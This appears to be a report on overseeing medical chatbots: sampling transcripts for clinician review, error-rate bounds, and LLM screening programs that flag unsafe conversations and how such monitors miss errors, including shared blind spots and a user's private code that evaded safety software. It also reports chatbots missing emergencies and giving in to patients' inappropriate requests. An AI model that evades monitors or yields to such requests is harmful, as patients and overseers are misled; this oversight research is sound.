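These figures probably overstate how many people Utah's strict option would exclude. Anyone seeking a renewal has already seen a prescriber, who may have a record even if the patient has no regular doctor. Patients without a retrievable record could also take the free telehealth appointment, so the option would exclude only those who refused or couldn't manage it. The memorandum doesn't estimate how many would. The figures are a better guide to how many people can't use a chatbot that a primary care practice reserves for its own patients.

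Premkumar, who leads Hartford's medical group, told Palmer that patients are better off connecting to a health system they trust than to "a random chatbot". People who don't belong to a health system may have only a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose 10,000 adults each have one health question, and 2,210 of them have no doctor. Suppose also that a clinic's chatbot makes a serious error in 0.5% of conversations with known patients and 1% of conversations with strangers, and that a general-purpose chatbot makes one in 2% of conversations.

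If the clinic admits everyone, its chatbot makes about 61 serious errors. If it admits only known patients, its chatbot makes 39, but the people it turns away receive another 44 from the general-purpose chatbot, which raises the town's total to 83. Restriction would lower the total if most of the excluded people saw a doctor instead, so a health system should find out where they go before it claims that restriction made people safer.

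A service can also help people it doesn't yet know become known patients. Utah's free appointment would do this, as would Hartford's planned version of PatientGPT for new patients. Both depend on having enough clinicians to take on the new patients.

### Bringing the conversation to a doctor

Patients who use ChatGPT can still show the conversation to their own doctor. Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, reports that Jordan Dale, chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, asks patients to walk him through it because he wants to see the questions as well as the answer. When patients have arrived with a different diagnosis that an AI tool gave them, he has found that they forgot to give it their full list of medications. He can also ask whether a certain movement eases the pain, which the patient may not have thought to type.

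Patients can share their chatbot conversations with clinicians without any restriction on use or new software, but most health systems have no organised way to receive them, according to Stingl and Kaplan's *How generative AI in health care is changing patient expectations* (2026). They describe the result as a "shadow record" of symptoms and advice that clinicians never see. Hartford partly addresses this by letting patients paste PatientGPT's summary into a message to their provider. A summary is quicker to read than a transcript, but it may not show how the patient worded the question.

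Clinicians can also ask patients whether they have looked up their symptoms with AI, as Nicole Lamoureaux, head of the National Association of Free and Charitable Clinics, recommends in TechTarget's *How health systems can navigate the rise of the consumer AI chatbot*. The article advises doctors not to shame patients for it, since patients who expect a scolding probably won't mention it.

The main practical obstacle is time. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and 32% bring a conversation that takes 5 minutes to read, reading them adds about half an hour to the day. The doctor also sees only the conversations of patients who come in. If ChatGPT tells a man that his chest pain is indigestion and he believes it, he has no reason to book the visit where his doctor could correct the mistake.

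## Reading a sample of transcripts

Even a practice that limits its chatbot to its own patients may have more transcripts than its clinicians can read. The clinicians can instead read a random sample to estimate how often the chatbot makes a serious error, meaning one that could plausibly lead to significant harm if the patient acted on it.

The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose transcripts that look interesting, or read only those that patients complain about, they may find faults but won't learn how common the faults are.

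### Drawing and scoring the sample

The organisation starts by deciding what counts as one item. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. They treated each session as one item if it had at least three messages, including one from each side. In one session a user mentioned self-harm and promised to contact someone, but Ash didn't give a crisis line until two sessions later. The researchers recorded an error, which they might not have done if they had treated each user's whole history as one item. But judging sessions one at a time can hide a problem that builds up over weeks.

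Next, a program draws items at random from a complete list for the period. Exclusions from that list need care. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, 2020) audited calls to two Danish out-of-hours services, where staff decide how urgently a caller needs care. They excluded calls with language difficulties and people who rang seven or more times in two weeks. That was reasonable for comparing doctors with nurses, but a chatbot audit with similar exclusions would miss some of the patients a chatbot is most likely to misunderstand.

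Reviewers then score each transcript against a rubric, a written list of questions with defined answers. The Danish rubric has 24 items, one of which rates the triage decision on a seven-point scale, from severe undertriage (too little care, with a risk of severe consequences) to severe overtriage (a completely irrelevant level of care). The points on the scale are defined by their effect on the patient, so a missed heart attack counts for more than clumsy wording.

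A rubric should also let reviewers say when they can't judge a transcript. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on false statements in medical chatbots' answers, reviewers could say they couldn't judge an excerpt without more research. Someone has to resolve those cases afterwards. If reviewers can't judge ten of 500 transcripts and find no serious errors in the rest, the share of transcripts in the sample with serious errors could be anywhere from 0 to 2%.

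*One note in three* (2026), a count of failures in AI-written clinical notes, argues that a failure rate depends on the review standard as well as on the product. Two hospitals that review transcripts with different rubrics therefore can't tell from their error rates whose chatbot is safer.

Some transcripts should go to two readers who don't see each other's scores, because even experienced reviewers disagree. In *Development and testing of the KERNset* (2017), Smits, Keizer and colleagues tested a Dutch rubric for telephone triage on 114 calls. Two raters from outside the service gave an item the same score 45% of the time, and came within one point of each other on a five-point scale 73% of the time. Raters who rescored a call four weeks later matched their own earlier scores only 55% of the time. Some raters were much stricter than others, with average scores from 2.42 to 3.30 out of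 4, although the calls were distributed at random. A new reviewer could therefore make a chatbot appear to improve or get worse.

Agreement can be much better on a narrow question. The psychologists who audited Ash decided whether a session contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and whether the chatbot had given crisis resources. They agreed in 332 of 343 cases (97%), and a third psychologist settled the rest. Organisations can also check the reviewers' work routinely. SECAmb, an English ambulance trust, has a *Telephone Triage Audit & Practice Development Policy and Procedure* (2025) for its call handlers. Under this policy, a manager or colleague reviews one audit a month from each person for whom auditing is a major part of the job.

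The last step is to compare the estimated error rate and its margin of uncertainty with a threshold that the organisation set before anyone saw the results. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) does this for a customer support agent. Experts found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 interactions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.6%, and the threshold was 5%. The whole interval is below the threshold, so the agent passed. But 5% would be far too lenient for medical advice, as it would allow 500 serious errors in 10,000 conversations.

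The plan should also specify what happens if the chatbot fails, such as barring it from a topic or halting its use. Any serious error that reviewers find should be corrected, even if the overall error rate is acceptable.

### How many transcripts are enough

The calculation for the Boston trial, where supervisors stopped none of 100 chats, works for a sample of any size. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, it has a probability 1 − *p* of containing none. Multiplying these probabilities for *n* transcripts gives the chance of seeing no error at all:

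*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If a service has 10,000 conversations a month and a serious error in one of every 1,000, about ten serious errors occur each month. If clinicians read 5% of the transcripts, or 500, their sample will contain half an error on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so in most months the reviewers would report a clean sample while about ten patients received dangerous advice.

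The same formula shows what a clean sample can rule out. To find the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms of both sides:

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3*

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If reviewers find no errors in *n* transcripts, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and adds that anyone who reports zero events should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them.

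| Transcripts read | Chance of seeing no error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound if reviewers find none | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 6% | 4 hours |
| 500 | 61% | 0.6% | 42 hours |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 250 hours |

Clinicians at this service would have to read about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. That is almost a third of the month's conversations, and reading them would take about two clinicians working 30 hours a week each.

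The formula doesn't include the total number of conversations, so reading 500 transcripts reveals nearly as much about a service with a million conversations as about one with 10,000. If a clinic with 400 conversations a month reads 10% of them and finds no errors in those 40, the upper bound on its error rate is about 7.5%. Doctronic could read 1% of its conversations, or about 3,000 a week assuming one per visitor, and get a bound of 0.1% if it found no errors. The total matters only when reviewers read a large share of the conversations. If exactly ten of the 10,000 conversations contained an error, reading about 2,600 transcripts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

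A rule that fixes the percentage of transcripts to review is therefore too weak for small services. A small clinic can compensate by combining its samples from several months, as long as the chatbot stays the same. Reviewers reading 20 transcripts a day, as Hartford planned, would take 150 days to read 3,000. In that time, a service with 10,000 conversations a month and the error rate in the example would make about 50 serious errors.

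The upper bound applies only to the group that reviewers sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups. If 60 of 600 clean transcripts are in Spanish, the bound is 0.5% overall but 5% for Spanish speakers.

In the audit of Ash, clinicians read 600 random sessions without seeing what the screening software had concluded. They found no session in which someone at risk went without crisis resources, so Stamatis and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.5% on the rate of such sessions. That bound is low largely because only six of the 600 sessions involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash gave crisis resources in all six, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among users who need them. (The rule of three doesn't work for a sample this small, so this figure comes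 from the full formula.)

### Reading more of the risky conversations

Reviewers can find more errors in the same time if they know where errors are likely. In stratified sampling with oversampling, they divide conversations into groups, or strata, and read a larger share of the conversations in the risky groups.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations concern chest pain, pregnancy or changes to medication, and eight of the ten serious errors are among them. Clinicians still read 500 transcripts, but take 400 from this riskier group and 100 from the rest. On average, they would find about three serious errors instead of 0.5, and the chance of finding none would fall from 61% to about 4%.

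They can't then report the raw error rate, because the sample contains far more risky conversations than the service does. If they find three errors in the 400 and none in the 100, the raw rate is 0.6%, six times the true one. To correct it, they weight each group's rate by its share of all conversations:

*overall rate = (0.1 × 3/400) + (0.9 × 0/100) = 0.075%*

This equals 7.5 errors a month, which is close to the actual ten. The design is weak for the ordinary group. Finding no errors in 100 transcripts leaves an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, so the 9,000 ordinary conversations could contain as many as 270 errors. An organisation should keep a reasonable sample of conversations that seem harmless, since its idea of what is risky may be wrong.

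Telephone services sometimes sample a single risky group of calls. *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* reports an audit of calls that operators had classified as "unwell for no clear reason". Of the 756 such calls in six months, the researchers drew 180 at random and could assess 164. In 31% of those 164, the operator had missed a keyword that pointed to a more specific problem. This finding is useful for training operators, but the audit did not measure the error rate in the other 10,866 calls the service registered.

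Researchers also use oversampling to test screening software. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, physicians checked 100 messages, half of which the software had marked as containing an error. The share of faulty messages in that set is therefore probably higher than in ordinary use.

### How the estimate can go wrong

Reviewers who miss errors make a chatbot look safer than it is. If they miss 40% of serious errors, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like 0.6 in 1,000. The chance that they find no serious errors in a sample of 500 transcripts rises from 61% to 74%, and they need to read about 5,000 transcripts instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With the two-thirds miss rate from Biro's simulation, they would need about 9,000.

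False alarms raise the estimate, and they can have a larger effect than misses when errors are rare. Suppose the same reviewers also mark 2 in every 1,000 sound transcripts as seriously wrong. They would report about 2.6 serious errors per 1,000, more than double the true rate. Suspected serious errors are few enough that a second reader can check them all quickly. Finding the missed errors takes much longer because they are scattered among the transcripts that reviewers passed. Planting test cases is an easier way to measure how many errors reviewers miss.

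Reviewers' loyalties may also influence their scores. Graversen and colleagues noticed that doctors rated calls more favourably when someone from their own professional background had handled them, and adjusted the results for this. But in the Dutch study, raters who knew the call handlers' voices scored calls much like raters from other services. It is unclear which result applies to a doctor who scores her employer's chatbot, but including some outside readers would help to find out.

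Combining several months of results can hide a change in the chatbot. Suppose reviewers read 600 transcripts a month for four months and find no serious errors. The developer then installs a new model that makes a serious error in 1% of conversations, and reviewers find six among the fifth month's 600 transcripts. Over the five months, the combined error rate is 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%, but patients now face a rate of 1%. The organisation should record the model version with each transcript and start a new count whenever the version or its instructions change. It will know little about the new version until reviewers have read several hundred transcripts.

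Even an unchanged chatbot can face different users. The customer support agent made errors in 9.3% of interactions during its trial and in 12.1% of the 13,615 consultations experts reviewed after its launch. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* notes that the mix of customers and how the company selected interactions for review may have differed, so the increase doesn't prove the agent got worse.

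### Precedents in chart review and telephone triage

Doctors in the United States have long checked samples of other clinicians' work. According to an undated American Medical Association table of state laws, 20 states required a physician to co-sign a set number or percentage of physician assistants' charts.

Georgia's rules for nurse practitioners resemble a stratified sample. According to the Georgia Composite Medical Board's *Notice of Intent to Amend Rules*, which proposed changes in April 2025, a physician generally has to review:

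- all records of patients who receive controlled substances, at least quarterly
- all records with an adverse outcome, within 30 days of its discovery
- 10% of the remaining records, at least once a year

Indiana's statute, as published by FindLaw, requires review of at least 10% of a physician assistant's prescription records during the first year of prescribing, within ten business days of the visit. After the first year, the physician decides what share is reasonable. Montana lets each practice decide the amount and frequency of review, according to the Administrative Rules of Montana's *Chart Review* (2024). California's law, as it stood in Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018), required supervising physicians to choose the cases they considered most dangerous to the patient. Reviewing those cases may find more problems than reviewing a random sample, but nobody can calculate an overall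 error rate from them.

The variation in these percentages suggests that states chose them by convention. Georgia's board calls its schedule the minimum accepted standard of medical practice, but its notice cites no study to support the 10% figure. AAPA (2017), the professional association of physician assistants, argues that rigid co-signature rules make care worse because they take physicians away from patients. Its members would gain from looser rules, but co-signing does take up physicians' time.

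These precedents only weakly support applying the same percentages to chatbots, such as the 5–10% of renewals that Utah's pilots plan to review each month once they reach the sampling stage. Chart review adds to other safeguards for nurse practitioners, who are licensed, can examine the patient, and in Georgia must be able to consult a physician immediately. But a chatbot is easier to assess in one respect, because every transcript comes from the same software. Reviewing 10% of a chatbot's 10,000 conversations gives 1,000 transcripts to judge it by, whereas reviewing 10% of the charts of 20 nurse practitioners with 500 charts each gives only 50 per person.

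Telephone triage is a closer match because the staff, like a chatbot, can't see or examine the patient. Routine audits often use small samples. At Badger, an English out-of-hours provider, senior clinicians score a random sample of each clinician's calls, giving 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion (Badger, 2022).

In the Danish study, 24 doctors took a two-day course and then assessed 1,294 recorded calls, with one assessor per call. They judged that clinically relevant undertriage, meaning that callers were directed to too little care, occurred in 3.7% of calls handled by nurses, 7.3% of those handled by general practitioners and 6.1% of those handled by other physicians. Nurses more often sent callers to a higher level of care than they needed. The sample included 430 nurse calls, so the nurses' true undertriage rate is probably between 2% and 6%. A sample this large gives a useful estimate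 because these errors are far more common than 1 in 1,000.

The nurses' service audited their calls regularly, which may have helped them. But they also used decision-support software and spent longer on each call, so the study doesn't show that the audits caused the better result.

Random samples can also make staff seem better at handling emergencies than they are, because emergencies are uncommon in routine contacts. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* tested Dutch out-of-hours centres with scripted cases and found that staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls. Smits and colleagues cite earlier research in which an average of about 10% of triage contacts were potentially unsafe, compared with about half when researchers posed as high-risk patients. Different definitions and rubrics may explain some of the gap. A health system that samples real transcripts should still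 test its chatbot with invented emergencies, because the sample may contain few real ones.

### The patients whose transcripts nobody reads

Sampling measures how well the chatbot performs, but it doesn't protect patients whose transcripts clinicians read too late or not at all. In the example with ten serious errors a month and 5% of transcripts read, on average, reviewers don't read the transcripts of 9.5 of the ten affected patients, so they can't know to call them. If reviewers miss 40% of the errors in the transcripts they read, they find an average of 0.3 a month, compared with six if they read every transcript.

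Delay reduces the benefit further. The Danish assessors took a median of 111 days to work through their calls, which was acceptable for research but too late to help the callers. Georgia's rules allow a physician to read an ordinary record almost a year after the visit. An organisation that reads 500 transcripts a month can read about 17 a day instead of the whole batch at the end. This takes the same total time, and a reviewer who finds dangerous advice may still be able to telephone the patient.

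Sampling helps later patients more than those who have already received bad advice. If reviewers find a fault that causes half of the ten monthly errors and the developer fixes it, five fewer patients a month will receive dangerous advice. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to monitor a chatbot whose errors are rare and usually slow to cause harm. A chatbot that advises people with chest pain also needs a safeguard that works during the conversation or soon after it.

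Sampling can also miss harmful conversations that other methods find. Besides the 600 random sessions, researchers studying Ash searched all 20,000 sessions with screening software and had psychologists read some of the flagged ones. They found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources. The reviewers of the random sample saw none, as expected, since a sample of 600 would contain on average 0.09 of those three.

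### What patients believe, and what they agree to

Patients may think a clinician is watching when nobody is. Ellis, Hamer and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Perceptions of Chatbot Supervision in Health Care Settings*, surveyed people who had used a large American health system's chatbot between July 2022 and September 2023. The chatbot was unsupervised and introduced itself as a "virtual assistant". Of 617 respondents, 209 (33.9%) failed to identify it as unsupervised: 101 thought it was a computer with a person watching in real time, 34 thought it was a real person, and 74 didn't know.

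These results are now mainly of historical interest, because chatbots and people's familiarity with them have changed a great deal. Only 20% of the people invited responded. The researchers oversampled users other than non-Hispanic white people, and these users were more likely to misjudge the supervision, so the unweighted 33.9% probably overstates the share of all the chatbot's users who misjudged it. Education made a larger difference than race or ethnicity. People with more than a four-year degree had about six times the odds of answering correctly as people with no more than a high school education.

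A patient who believes that a nurse is following his conversation may describe chest pain and wait for her to step in. The notice "Clinicians review conversations" would be true of a service whose clinicians read 5% of them, but it would encourage this belief. A clearer notice would say that no one is watching live, that a clinician may read the conversation later and that most conversations go unread. It should appear before the patient types anything, along with instructions for an emergency.

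Sampling also means a stranger, or someone at the patient's own clinic, may read about an embarrassing symptom. US medical privacy law generally lets a hospital use patients' records to assess quality without asking each patient, but patients may not expect this to include their conversations with a chatbot. If they find out later, they may stop mentioning the symptoms that most affect what the chatbot should tell them.

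Reviewing transcripts only from users who give permission can bias the sample. The audit of Ash covered only users who had opted into sharing their data for research, and Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from others in distress, trust or engagement. If people in a crisis are less likely to opt in, the sample will contain too few of the conversations that reviewers most need to see.

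Removing names protects privacy but prevents reviewers from helping the patient. In the Danish study, students covered identifying details in the recordings with beeps before the assessors heard them. A health system could instead give reviewers transcripts without names and have another staff member keep the key that links each transcript to a patient. A reviewer who finds dangerous advice would ask that staff member to arrange a call with the patient. Patients should know about this arrangement in advance, including that a clinician may contact them about something they told the chatbot.

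## Using software to choose what a clinician reads

A random sample leaves most transcripts unread, but software can screen all of them and send the worrying ones to a clinician. The chatbot itself can escalate a conversation when it detects a danger sign or has low confidence in its reply. A separate screening program, often another language model, can also score each transcript and flag some for review. Hartford planned to have such a program evaluate every PatientGPT conversation.

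### When the chatbot hands over

The simplest escalation rules use fixed thresholds, so clinicians can predict exactly what they will do. *PROMBot-HSM-AF*, a trial protocol, describes a chatbot that checks on patients after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. It alerts the clinical team if systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) reaches 180 or falls below 90, if the patient reports new chest pain, or if three check-ins in a row go unanswered. Hospitals used similar rules before the current chatbots. AAMCNews' *How AI is helping doctors communicate with patients* describes a New York service that asks heart failure patients about their weight and breathing and can alert a clinician to call them.

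Patients who type freely rarely describe danger in neat terms, so a language model has to recognise it in ordinary language. It may recognise a warning sign but still draw the wrong conclusion. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 variants each (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Most of these errors concerned a man with worsening asthma. ChatGPT identified his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but concluded that it didn't prove his lungs were failing.

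The 64 responses covered only two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, so 52% is a poor estimate for emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Its crisis banner, which links to the 988 suicide helpline, was less predictable and appeared for only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

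Newer models also miss emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care for four of 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash for eight and Grok 4.1 for 11.

Telling a chatbot to escalate whenever it is unsure would catch some of these cases, but it can bring back the workload of full review. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tested safety rules that clinicians wrote for mental health chatbots. A program extracted facts from each conversation, and the rules turned those facts into a verdict. The researchers sent every conversation with an undetermined fact to review, which meant 42 of 294 conversations in one test set and 431 of 500 in another, made up of borderline health questions.

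### How many flags are correct

A screening program can catch a mistake that the chatbot didn't detect. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe conversations that it doesn't flag. Clinicians also need to know what share of the flags are correct, which depends on how common unsafe conversations are.

Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations a month and 100 of them are unsafe. A program with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 99,900 safe conversations, or 4,995. Clinicians therefore receive 5,085 flagged conversations, of which about 1.8% are unsafe.

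| | 95% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Safe conversations flagged | 4,995 | 999 |
| Total flags | 5,085 | 1,089 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| Clinician hours at 5 minutes each | 424 | 91 |
| Unsafe conversations missed | 10 | 10 |

Raising specificity from 95% to 99% cuts the reading time by nearly four-fifths, but the program still misses ten unsafe conversations. The general formula is

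*share of flags that are correct = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c))*

where *p* is the share of conversations that are unsafe, *s* is sensitivity and *c* is specificity.

A program can be very useful even if 98% of its flags are wrong. Reading all 100,000 transcripts would take 8,333 hours, or about 83 hours per unsafe conversation found. Reading only the flagged ones would take less than five hours per unsafe conversation found at 95% specificity, and about one hour at 99%.

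Reviewers may get used to dismissing flags. At 95% specificity, they would see about 55 false alarms for every real problem. If they missed 40% of the unsafe conversations that were flagged, they would find 54 of the month's 100. The other 46 would go uncorrected, even though a clinician had read most of them.

An organisation can reduce false alarms by raising the program's threshold for flagging a session, but the program will then usually miss more real risks. In September 2025, Stamatis and colleagues used a low threshold in their audit of Ash, the mental health chatbot. A language model read each session four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a session counted as flagged if the model detected a risk in at least one reading. Psychologists then read the 276 flagged sessions that Ash's own safety software hadn't already caught, and confirmed a risk in 45 (16%).

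That was more reading than the team could sustain, so in December it required the model to detect a risk at least three times out of four. The psychologists then had 68 sessions to read and confirmed a risk in 35 (51%). The stricter rule would have excluded 318 of the September sessions, in which the model had detected a risk only once or twice. The team found no one at risk in these sessions who had gone without crisis resources. By the rule of three, the true rate of such failures in this group could still be as high as 0.9%.

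### How screening programs compare with clinicians

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 134 studies that used language models to evaluate medical AI, but only 22 concerned medical communication. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and an AI assistant that answers questions about surgery. Two physicians assessed each exchange separately, then settled any disagreements, with a third physician's help if necessary. The language model that judged the exchanges had the clinic's approved guidance and followed the same decision steps as the physicians.

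The program flagged 322 of the 357 responses that the physicians had judged incorrect, a sensitivity of 90.2%. It passed 878 of the 928 correct ones, a specificity of 94.6%. (The paper swaps the two labels because it treats a correct response as the positive result.) These rates are almost the same as in the worked example, but 87% of the flags were right because 28% of the assistant's responses were incorrect. If only one in 1,000 had been incorrect, fewer than 2% of the program's flags would have been right.

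The program passed 35 incorrect responses, 30 of them to questions the assistant was supposed to handle. Many of these responses were probably not dangerous, because "incorrect" included incomplete answers and unnecessary advice to seek emergency care. Collaco and colleagues analysed the 50 false alarms, half of which were answers the program had flagged as too vague or incomplete. They did no similar analysis of the incorrect responses that the program passed.

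Omissions are harder to detect because nothing in the text is false. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked three language models to find chatbot answers that left out information a patient needed. The models barely separated complete from incomplete answers, scoring 0.49 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians using the models to choose what to read would have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

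Even when a model and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they identified the same problem only about a quarter of the time. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's explanation cited missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. Both additions seem reasonable, but a developer who relied on the model's explanation would not fix the problem the clinician found.

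These results may understate what current software can do, because DeLucia and colleagues tested two older open models and the small GPT-5 Mini. For one of the two sets of answers, they also used another language model to apply the clinicians' criteria. The Mayo program's task was also easier, because it could compare each answer with approved guidance. This suggests that a screening program is more dependable when it has something specific to check answers against.

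Other studies found programs that were much stricter or more lenient than clinicians:

- In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main screening model called 44% of 120 responses unsafe, while most clinicians on the panel called only 6.7% unsafe. It caught every response they considered unsafe, but only 15% of its flags were correct. With about eight unsafe responses in the set, the sensitivity estimate is very uncertain.
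- In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the top rating to 61 of 88 conversations. Two medically trained reviewers, after settling their disagreements, gave it to 42.

A health system therefore has to test its program against its own clinicians to learn whether to expect too many flags or too few. Measuring overall agreement is not enough, because a program can agree well with clinicians overall and still miss serious cases. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested four models on simulated conversations about suicide risk. GPT-4o agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.76 compared with 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the four models missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm.

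### When the screener and the chatbot make the same mistake

If a chatbot recommends an unsafe dose because its training data contained outdated advice, a screening program built on the same model may fail to flag the dose. Suppose 20 of 100 unsafe conversations result from false information that both programs learned in training. If the screener misses all 20 and catches 90% of the other 80, its sensitivity is 72%, but a hospital that had tested it only on other kinds of error would think it was 90%.

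Mayo's assistant and its screening program both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Collaco and colleagues warn that this may have affected their results, and that both systems could make the same errors because the clinical evidence available to them overlapped. They did not test a different model. In the suicide-risk study, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians best on conversations that GPT-4o had produced, which is some reassurance. However, clinicians also agreed with one another best on those conversations, which may just have been easier to judge.

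Using several models doesn't guarantee that one will detect what the others miss. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots gave in to patients' inappropriate requests in simulated emergency care. A panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on when a chatbot had given in. But one physician judged that the chatbot had avoided the issue in 5% of the 95 conversations, and the other judged so in 11%, while the panel never reached that verdict. *AI Consilium* cites another comparison, by Williams and colleagues, in which combining the verdicts of several models improved agreement with clinicians only slightly.

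Running the same model several times, as in the Ash audit, reduces the effect of its random variation. This is worthwhile because the comparison model in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* gave a different verdict on about 10% of conversations when the researchers ran it again. Repeated runs won't correct an error that the model makes every time.

Giving the screener different information may help more. It could check the chatbot's advice against the patient's medication list, or apply fixed rules to doses. Ash's safety software reads the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies, so a reassuring reply can't influence it. But this software can miss danger too. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the safety software didn't react, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly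 and gave crisis resources.

### Checking the transcripts without flags

Clinicians who read only flagged transcripts can tell how many flags are false, but not how many unsafe conversations the program missed. For example, the program could overlook every error about pregnancy without these clinicians noticing. The organisation therefore also needs reviewers to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, without knowing that the program passed them.

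In the worked example, ten of the 94,915 unflagged conversations are unsafe. Clinicians would have to read about 24,600 unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A smaller sample can only rule out a very bad screening program. If clinicians read 1,000 unflagged transcripts and find nothing unsafe, up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations, or about 285, could still be unsafe. Since the program flagged 90 unsafe conversations, its sensitivity could then be as low as 24%. If they read 3,000 and found nothing unsafe, that lower limit would rise to about 49%.

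The Ash audit also had too few cases to estimate sensitivity precisely. In the random sample of 600 sessions, the screening model flagged all six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but that result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 54% to 100%.

Test conversations with planted errors give a more precise estimate of the program's sensitivity than a random sample does for the same effort. If the program flags 45 of 50, its sensitivity for errors of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. But a random sample may turn up an error that the testers didn't think to plant.

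### Who answers a flag

A flag protects the patient only if someone acts on it in time. In *CardioAI*, a study of software that monitors cancer patients for heart damage, clinicians worried about alerts that arrive outside office hours. One said it was a significant challenge to identify "who's gonna take charge if there's a red flag".

Most health conversations take place outside clinic hours, so a service needs someone on duty at night. The worked example produces about seven flags an hour, which one clinician can read in 35 minutes. At 99% specificity there would be only 1.5 flags an hour. The service would still need five or six clinicians to cover every shift, but they would have much more time to call patients.

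*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how this worked for Sona, a wellness chatbot. Users filled in a questionnaire that covered suicidal thoughts. In the study's second phase, a language model also read each transcript after the conversation ended. Either could trigger an alert in the clinical team's messaging channel. The first clinician to take the case posted an "eyes" emoji there to let colleagues know. This prevents two people from calling the same patient, but a service also needs a named person to take alerts that nobody claims.

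In the second phase, clinicians provided 24-hour cover, but only five days a week. They started trying to contact the user an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, and never took longer than 58 minutes. For alerts from conversations, these figures exclude any time before the chat ended. Clinicians reached 73 of the 172 people who triggered alerts (42%), compared with 25 of 81 (31%) in the first phase, when cover was limited to weekdays and ended at 7:30pm. The team also added text messages in the second phase, which may have helped.

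Other services respond more slowly or only during the day. In *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review*, staff at a British cancer service monitored patients' most serious symptom alerts from 9am to 5pm on weekdays. Their median response time was 47 minutes and the longest was six hours. A telephone helpline served as a fallback. Under the heart chatbot's protocol, a nurse should call within one hour during working hours and within four hours at other times. A four-hour wait may be acceptable for a high blood pressure reading but not for a possible heart attack.

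If a Sona user didn't answer, clinicians emailed crisis resources and called up to three more times over the next three days. In a clinical trial described in *Suicide risk and REDCap*, staff reached participants on the first attempt after 33% of 55 alerts, and within three attempts after 69%. For Sona users at immediate risk, the team could also contact a person the user had named at enrolment, or ask local emergency services to check on the user. A clinician should make that decision, because most of a screening program's flags may be false and an unexpected visit can frighten someone who was never in danger.

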